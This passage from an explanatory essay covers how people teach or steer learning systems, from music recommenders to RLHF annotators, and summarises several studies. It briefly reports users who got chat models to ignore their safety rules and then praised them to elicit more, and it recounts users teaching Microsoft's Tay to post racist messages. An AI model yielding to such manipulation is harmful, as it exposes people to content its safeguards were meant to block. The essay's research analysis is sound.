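She may give up some enjoyment now because her response to one song affects which songs she gets later. If there is only one song, she has nothing to plan for and acts like the naive listener. The model predicts that people will respond differently if they hold different beliefs about the algorithm or expect more from it in the future, and both effects appeared in the experiment.

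The model fits less well when the two are combined. Listeners who expect no recommendations have no reason to care how the system learns, so information about this should matter much more to those who do expect them. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of such a difference. They suggest that people generally think likes are the best way to influence an algorithm, and that the listeners who expected no recommendations may have acted out of habit. Another possibility is that these listeners were teaching without expecting any personal benefit. They had read that the researchers were trying to learn what people like, and may have wanted to help by expressing their opinions in whatever form the system would detect.

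The experiment measures averages, so it can't show how many people adapted. The average number of ratings would rise by 3.6 if everybody rated a few more songs or if a minority rated many more. Two people's changes can also cancel out if one presses "like" more often to get similar songs and the other presses it less often to avoid them.

### Being watched, looking fair and pleasing the experimenter

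Telling people that an algorithm is learning from them can change their behavior without making them want to teach it. In the 2023 experiments, only the trainers saw a webcam icon, which may have made them feel watched, even though everyone presumably knew that the researchers would record their choices. The 2026 study provides some evidence against this explanation, because people who agreed to the training without reading about it knew that their choices would be used and still didn't change their behavior. They may not have been paying much attention, though. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 610 people in which the threat of a data leak did not affect how they later bargained with algorithms, but worrying about a leak isn't the same as feeling watched while making a choice.

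This is less of a problem in the music experiment. All the participants knew that the system would learn from their behavior, and the two halves differed only in whether they expected to receive recommendations. Being watched therefore can't easily explain why one half rated and skipped more songs. A wish to look fair can't easily explain it either, because skipping a song doesn't make anyone look fair.

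It's still plausible that people rejected some offers because they wanted to look fair. Doing so cost them less than a cent per round, and the 2025 experiment doesn't rule this out, because someone who wants to look fair would reject low offers there too. Raising the stakes would help test this explanation, as Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved. It would also help to let some people train the AI in a way that no researcher could trace back to them.

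Participants may also try to do what they think the experimenter wants. If a researcher says the system will give more weight to likes, they may press "like" more often to cooperate. Cen and colleagues answer that people also changed behavior their instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, those who heard about listening time rated fewer songs. This is a reasonable argument, though people concentrating on one thing may do less of another. Cen and colleagues also report that hearing about likes significantly changed how much listening time varied, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

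Their other evidence is stronger. Telling people they would receive recommendations gave them no hint about what to do, yet it changed every behavior the researchers measured. People listened to each song for less time, which looks more like sorting through songs than enjoying them. This is some evidence against the explanation that they had just become more interested in the music. The effect on ratings was also larger for people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 more, compared with 1.5 for the others), who would presumably gain most from good recommendations.

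After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47 percent of the answers described doing so deliberately. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied across ten sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested the behavior, so some people may have reported it to please the researchers. But many described specific habits, such as browsing privately or keeping several accounts, which are hard to explain that way.

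### Teaching and steering

Someone can choose an action for its effect on a learner without wanting the learner to know the truth. A teacher wants the learner to form a true belief, for example about what she likes or thinks is fair, while someone who steers wants the learner to act in a way that suits her, which may require it to hold a false belief. In Ho and colleagues' formula for a teacher, the weight κ multiplies the change in the learner's belief. For someone who steers, κ would instead multiply the value to her of what the learner will do next.

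Teaching an algorithm and steering it often lead a person to the same action, because an algorithm that has learned what she likes will give her what she likes. Cen and colleagues similarly distinguish models of people who want an algorithm to reach the correct decision from models of people who want a favorable one, such as a loan applicant who wants approval whether or not she can repay.

One study participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. The thumbs-up was mostly teaching. A system that takes it literally will wrongly infer that the participant likes the song, but will still learn that they want more punk, as they intended.

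Cen and colleagues explain their model with the example of a woman who likes cat videos but thinks that watching one will fill her feed with them. Suppose that watching this one is worth 1 point to her, and that she expects to see ten more videos, worth 0.2 points each if they are all about cats and 0.5 each if they are varied. She gets 3 points in total if she watches and 5 if she doesn't, so she scrolls past. A literal observer concludes that she doesn't like cat videos. She wants the platform to act on this false conclusion because she expects that it would otherwise show her too many of them. If she could tell it that she likes an occasional cat video, she would have no reason to mislead it.

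The ultimatum game shows how differently the two aims can distort the same preference. In an invented example, an observer assumes that a woman accepts an offer of x dollars with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m) / 0.5))

where m is the offer that she would accept half the time. With nobody to train, she accepts $3 half the time, so m is 3. While teaching an AI to make fair offers, she accepts $3 only a quarter of the time. A literal observer then estimates m at 3.55 and expects her to be fussier than she really is. If she is instead training an AI to accept her own low offers, she might take $1 nine times in ten. The observer now puts m slightly below zero, and concludes that she would usually agree to receive nothing at all.

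Treating the person as a teacher corrects the first mistake but can make the second one worse. A pragmatic observer who sees her accept $1 may think she is deliberately showing that $1 is acceptable. To avoid this, he has to consider how she would benefit from the AI's later behavior. Some people don't want anything useful from the learner. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

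Companies may also misread their own tests. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that tries out a new algorithm and finds that people press "like" more often. The platform would normally keep the new algorithm, but people might be pressing the button more because they are less happy with the recommendations and want to change them.

### Skipping a song one likes

Steering can do harm even when the platform wants exactly what its users want. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60 percent tried to influence what it showed them. Some watched videos of the "correct" type to the end even when they weren't interested. Others hid interests such as hiking or religion.

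They then modeled a platform that shows new users a range of content and bases its later recommendations on what they choose. Both sides benefit when the user enjoys the content, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game. But if the platform interprets people literally, users with minority tastes may avoid content that everybody likes, because consuming it would make them look like the majority.

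Suppose that 20 percent of listeners prefer jazz and the rest prefer hits. A new listener hears one song of each kind, and the platform then recommends the kind she more probably prefers. Jazz lovers who aren't thinking about the algorithm finish 80 percent of jazz songs and 60 percent of hits, while the other listeners finish 16 percent of jazz songs and 90 percent of hits. If a jazz lover finishes both songs, the platform estimates a 0.45 probability that she prefers jazz, so it recommends hits. If she finishes the jazz song and skips the hit, the estimate is 0.83 and she gets jazz. She may therefore skip a hit that she would have enjoyed, in which case the platform correctly infers that she prefers jazz but underestimates how much she would have liked that song.

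In Haupt and colleagues' model, this behavior can also harm other people with the same tastes. If enough jazz lovers start skipping hits that the group finishes only 30 percent of them, a platform that updates its statistics will put the probability that someone who finishes both songs is a jazz lover at only 0.29. A jazz lover then has even more reason to skip the hit.

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. The platform could recommend minority content more often than its estimates justify, so that our jazz lover gets jazz even at 0.45. It could start a new listener with songs that she will probably enjoy but that still reveal her tastes. Or it could promise to ignore what people do with universally popular content, which would work like an automatic private mode.

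With that promise, the jazz lover can enjoy the hit, and the probability that she prefers jazz rises to 0.56 just from her finishing the jazz song. But the platform loses some useful evidence about everyone else. It would now recommend jazz to 16 percent of the listeners who prefer hits, up from 1.6 percent when it took both songs into account. The promise works only if listeners hear about it and believe it, since someone who doubts it will go on skipping hits.

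## Annotators and demonstration writers for language models

Listeners on a music service may never think about the algorithm that learns from them. People who write and judge answers for language models presumably do, since producing training data is their job, but they aren't necessarily teaching. A person comparing two answers can simply report which one she thinks is better, or she can teach by choosing the one that will correct a mistake she thinks the model is making.

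### Four kinds of data

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then use data from people to change how it behaves. In a demonstration, a person writes a complete answer for the model to imitate. In a pairwise choice, an annotator reads two answers and picks one. In a rating, an annotator scores a single answer, for example on how harmful it is. Users provide a fourth kind of data when they praise an answer, correct it or rephrase their request during a chat.

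*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of using comparisons. Annotators rank answers, and the developer combines the rankings if several people judged the same answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to give scores that match the rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

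A language model can also do the rating. Coyne calls this a major new trend and cites early studies in which AI raters did about as well as people, or better, at a much lower cost. Those studies don't show what share of ratings now comes from people. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) warns against treating AI judges as a straightforward replacement for people, because the AI judges in its experiments relied on superficial cues. In constitutional AI, one version of this method, the model judges answers by written principles. The people who choose those principles have the teacher's role, because they choose them for their effect on the model.

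### What annotators are asked to judge

In their guidelines, developers can ask annotators what they like or what the model should do. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators and suggests a question that would cue each. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to new cases ("Which best fits company policy?"), give evidence about facts or about other people's views ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"), or exercise some authority of their own as representatives of the public ("Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?").

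The best-known guidelines Coyne discusses date from 2022 and are less clear. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. DeepMind's researchers asked annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

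Coyne points out that someone reading the InstructGPT instruction can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or the standards of her community. If annotators choose different standards, the reward model learns from answers to different questions.

An annotator who is asked what the model should do can answer literally, without trying to teach it. Suppose she enjoys jokes but thinks a model should answer tax questions plainly. She picks the joking answer if she is instructed to choose the one she likes, and the plain answer if she is instructed to choose what the model should say. Both choices are honest, but she is teaching only if her choice also depends on what she expects the model to learn from it.

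### The standard model of a choice

The reward model needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

r(A) is how good the annotator thinks answer A is. The formula is the Boltzmann rule from the lawn example, with two options and a temperature of 1. A learner that uses this rule is a literal observer, because it doesn't allow for choices meant to correct it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) remarks that researchers often assume, without thinking about it, that annotators' labels follow the preference model.

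Suppose an annotator slightly prefers long answers for a certain kind of question, and would choose the long one with probability 0.6. In the formula, the long answer is worth 0.41 more to her than the short one. The learner's hypotheses include this preference and a stronger one, under which she would choose the long answer with probability 0.9 (a difference in value of 2.2).

Picking the short answer multiplies the odds in favor of the slight preference by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Picking the long one multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Starting from even odds, the learner's belief in the annotator's true preference rises to 0.8 in the first case and falls to 0.4 in the second. A pedagogic annotator would therefore pick the short answer, although she likes the long one slightly better.

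A pragmatic learner would expect this, so it would take the short answer to mean a slight preference and the long answer a strong one. If the annotator is literal, she picks the long answer 60 percent of the time, and each time the learner wrongly becomes certain that her preference is strong.

The teacher's choice depends heavily on what the learner thinks is possible. Suppose the learner also considers a third possibility, that she prefers short answers and chooses the long one only 20 percent of the time, and it starts out treating all three as equally likely. The short answer lowers the probability it assigns to the truth from 0.33 to 0.31, while the long answer raises it to 0.35, so the same teacher should now pick the long answer.

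She also has less reason to go against her preference when she labels many similar pairs. With ten pairs and the same three possibilities, she teaches best by choosing the long answer six times, which brings the learner's belief in the truth to 0.94, compared with 0.88 for five long answers and 0.79 for seven. A literal annotator also chooses the long answer six times in ten on average, but chooses it exactly six times in only about a quarter of batches. The teacher's labels therefore look like those of a very regular literal annotator, and a developer who mistakes her for one loses nothing.

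An annotator can mislead the model if she keeps correcting it after it has learned the lesson. Suppose she thinks models are long-winded and picks the short answer 80 percent of the time to make the point. A learner that takes her choices literally will conclude that the short answer is worth 1.39 more to her than the long one, when it is worth 0.41 less.

The learner may be dealing with more than one person. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes the probability in the model as the preference of a whole population, with each label a random draw from it. A probability of 0.6 for the long answer could then mean that each person chooses it 60 percent of the time, or that 60 percent of people always choose it and the rest always choose the short one. A developer who wants to infer annotators' habits, as some learners infer a trainer's strategy from her feedback, has to record who made each choice.

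### Reasons for annotators not to teach

An annotator has to know what a learner believes in order to correct it. In the procedure Coyne describes, people rank answers before the reward model has learned from their rankings, so they can't see what it will get wrong. They can still notice faults in the answers, and an annotator who has read a hundred long-winded ones may well form an opinion about what the language model needs to learn.

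Selecting people for agreement also discourages teaching. In the example, suppose the other annotators each choose the long answer 60 percent of the time, and the developer scores each person by how often she matches a randomly chosen colleague. A teacher who picks the short answer matches 40 percent of the time. A literal annotator, who picks the long answer 60 percent of the time, matches 52 percent of the time. Someone who always picks the long answer matches 60 percent of the time and gets the best score. This scoring therefore favors people who guess what most others will say over both teachers and literal annotators. If everybody guesses this way, the learner will see a slight preference as an overwhelming one.

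Many annotators may also be less deliberate than either type. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*, annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences. Someone who planned to teach the model should be more likely to remember which answer she chose, though she could lose track in a long session. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

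A filter like that could also remove teachers. If a teacher picks the short answer until the model has improved and then goes back to the long one, the filter counts her choices as contradictory.

### Taking the learner's ability into account

None of the annotator studies discussed here directly tests whether annotators choose answers based on what a model will infer from them. The closest is an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which used videos of a self-driving car to test whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think the learner is.

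Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the car to drive badly has good reason to prefer the inland road, even if the video shows the car passing the cliff safely. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the annotator judges each action by how well things would go if the car then drove as she expects it to, not as a perfect driver would.

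In their experiment, one group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive, knowing that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. After exclusions, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would prefer caution more strongly than a random person from the good-drive group about 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video.

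The evidence is only suggestive. Of the 259 participants, the researchers removed 113 through filtering and quality checks and another 8 at random to make the groups equal. They also analyzed only the choices people felt extremely confident about. Seeing a crash may also make people warier of fast driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues answer that people who saw the crash also wrote less favorably about the car's skills, but this doesn't show that their opinion of the car changed their choices.

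These annotators were thinking about what the car can do, not about what it believes. They resemble a parent who recommends the quiet road to a nervous new driver. Such advice is sensible, and in Dandekar and colleagues' simulations it usually helped when labelers judged the learner's ability correctly. A simulated agent that made no random moves earned 7.92 points when the labeler knew this, but only 3.49 when the labeler expected a little randomness. However, the advice can go out of date. A learner that takes it literally may conclude that the annotator dislikes speed, and keep driving slowly after its skills improve.

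### Asking people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change the annotators instead of the observer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and interfaces can make people's choices fit the preference model an algorithm assumes.

The study mainly compared two models of how people choose between paths. Under "partial return", people prefer the path that collects more points. Under "regret", they prefer the path with better decisions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake under regret, even if it won. Participants learned the rules and points of a delivery game on a grid and then compared short stretches of driving.

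When the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, people's choices moved reliably towards the intended model, even though nobody told them to use the number. Each group had around 40 people. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked for both models, with ten people per group. When they moved to a different game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

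Changing only the question had weaker effects. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

| Question | Intended standard | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points collected | Small shift as intended |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | No reliable shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points collected plus prospects at the end | No reliable shift as intended, but a shift towards quality of decisions |

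The question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the tests compared individual choices. Choices by the same person aren't independent, so even the reliable shifts are less certain than they look. The last row shows that a developer can't assume annotators will interpret a question as she meant it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two models mostly coincide when annotators judge single answers from a language model, so choosing wording that favors one of them matters more for tasks with many steps. Their broader idea would apply to teaching too. A developer with a literal learner could tell annotators, "Choose the answer you think is better, and don't try to correct the model." Nobody in these experiments received such an instruction, so we don't know how well people would follow it.

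Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also write that annotators sometimes override their own judgment to instill norms in a model. They cite Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum game experiments for this, but nobody in those experiments compared a model's answers.

### Letting annotators explain

An annotator who can only pick one of two answers has to pick the one she likes less to show that her preference is slight. She would have no reason to do this if she could say "I like the long one a bit better." But when she gives explanations, the learner also has to decide how to interpret what she doesn't mention.

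Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that annotators explain their choices as teachers would. In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as color, shape and weight. If someone says she chose a mushroom for its color and shape, the learner infers that the other four features didn't matter. It then generates more comparisons by swapping some of those four features between the mushrooms, and assumes that she would still choose the one with the color and shape she liked.

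If the mushrooms differ in all four unmentioned features, there are 15 ways to swap one or more of them, so a single choice yields 15 extra comparisons. These let the method learn quickly, but they also make it risky. Eight of the 15 swap the weight, so if weight did matter to her and she forgot to say so, some of those eight may have the wrong answer.

In simulations, the method learned a more accurate reward from fewer comparisons than standard training did, especially when few features mattered. The simulated annotators always named exactly the right features. Peng and colleagues then tested 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and again found that the full method did best. People who explained their choices didn't take detectably longer than those who only chose.

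But the participants had read a list saying how much each feature was worth, so they knew what to mention. The study shows that a learner can benefit from treating explanations as lessons when people know their own preferences that well. It can't show whether annotators omit a feature because it is irrelevant, because they are tired, or because they have never noticed that they care about it. Peng and colleagues also warn that swapping features is harder with text, since one can't easily swap the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

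### Annotators who want to steer

An annotator may care about what the model does without caring whether it infers her preferences correctly. Suppose three annotators want a model's answers to be 100, 200 and 600 words long, and the developer uses the average of the lengths they ask for, which is 300. If the third annotator asks for 1,500 words, the average rises to the 600 she wants, but the developer now has a false belief about her preference. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 200 words, and she couldn't raise it by exaggerating.

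Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for annotators who compare answers. They prove that existing methods for combining different people's preferences give annotators a reason to misreport their own. In the worst case, one strategic annotator can ruin the result for everybody by exaggerating her preference about a feature that matters little to anyone, including her.

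They also prove that any method guaranteeing that no annotator can ever gain by misreporting will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k annotators. The proof uses a classic result that a voting method with this guarantee must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, feature by feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under further assumptions, annotators have only a small incentive to misreport, and it shrinks as each of them labels more pairs. These results concern what strategic annotators could achieve and don't measure how many there are. An annotator who labels a tiny part of a large dataset, for a model she may never use, has little to gain from steering the model.

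The median protects against steering, but it can also limit honest teaching. If the third person knows that long answers are better for a reason the other two have missed, she can't get the developer to give her view more weight by expressing it more strongly.

### People who write model answers

Demonstration writers have more reason to teach than people who compare answers. For example, someone writes a sample letter of complaint to an imaginary landlord only so that a model can learn from it. InstructGPT's researchers also graded job applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts, which would have encouraged applicants to clearly show the qualities the researchers wanted.

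For a learner that imitates, however, the best demonstration is usually a good answer, just as an efficient run would be the best demonstration for a partner who plays the same grid of colored tiles. A writer who is teaching may therefore produce the same letter as one who is simply doing the task well.

A writer's demonstrations differ from the behavior she wants when she exaggerates to teach. Suppose she thinks three in ten medical answers should tell the reader to see a doctor, but she includes this advice in six in ten to make sure the model learns it. A model that imitates her will give the advice about twice as often as she thinks it should. This is the same mistake made by the piano students who took their teacher's exaggeration for part of the piece.

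Developers could look for this by having the demonstration writers also answer some questions for readers who need the answers. If the writers recommend seeing a doctor more often in demonstrations than in real replies to similar questions, they are probably emphasizing it for the model or for whoever grades their work.

### Reactions in chat logs

Users' reactions pose the opposite problem, because a developer may treat a reaction as a lesson when the user didn't mean to teach. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of conversations. The people in LMSYS had come to a website to compare models, while those in WildChat got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations.

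Liu and colleagues labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction, and praise was rare. A user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a graph is presumably trying to get a better graph, and doesn't necessarily think that every future graph should have a label there.

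Praise can mislead a literal learner even more. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from users who got the model to ignore its safety rules and then praised it to steer the conversation toward more of the same. A developer who trained on their praise would reward the behavior she wanted to prevent.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. These are the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, with conversations from WildChat:

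| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but left the model worse than before on the harder ones. A second model showed the same contrast between the two kinds of rewriting, although with LMSYS conversations the complaints didn't improve its score on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are already clear, and that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed. We would expect this if each complaint was about one conversation but the model learned it as a general lesson.

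The data were also noisy. In the hand-labeled conversations, only 61 percent of the messages that the automatic method identified as feedback were feedback, and the method missed nearly two thirds of the actual feedback. Some of the disappointing results may come from these errors rather than from misreading what users meant.

### An experiment to settle it

Researchers could test whether annotators teach by varying only what the learner seems to believe. They would first measure each participant's own preference by having her compare many pairs of short and long answers, with no mention of training. Suppose she picks the long answer 60 percent of the time.

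She would then learn that her next choice will train a model, and she would see the model's current prediction of that choice. Nobody would ask her to correct the model. Half of the participants would see a predicted 90 percent chance of choosing the long answer, and the other half would see 30 percent. The researchers could show both predictions without lying by starting real models from different assumptions.

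A literal annotator will choose the long answer 60 percent of the time, whether the model expects that figure to be 90 percent or 30 percent. A teacher will choose the short answer in the first case. In the second, she will choose the long one, which doubles the odds of the truth against the model's current view. If a quarter of participants are perfect teachers and the rest are literal, the long answer will get 45 percent of choices in the first case and 70 percent in the second. In this simple setting, the gap equals the share of teachers.

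The display might also influence people for other reasons, since some may go along with the model's prediction and others may resent being predicted. A further group should therefore see the same predictions but be told that the model can no longer be trained. Only the part of the gap that disappears in this group would count as evidence that people were trying to influence the model.

To separate teaching from steering, the researchers could let some participants correct the model directly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an interface that could be adapted for this. It fits a preference model to a person's choices, shows her what the model has inferred about the three most important dimensions, and lets her adjust her preference on each using a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". A teacher would set the scale to her true preference and go back to choosing the answers she likes.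 Someone who wants to steer would choose a more extreme setting than her earlier choices justify, particularly if the model will write answers for her.

The researchers could also pay some participants a bonus for agreeing with other annotators. If teaching appears without the bonus and disappears with it, the way developers check their annotators would matter more than any natural tendency to teach. Working annotators would be the best participants, since volunteers who have just seen what a model inferred incorrectly about them may be much keener to correct it than someone who has already judged hundreds of pairs that day.
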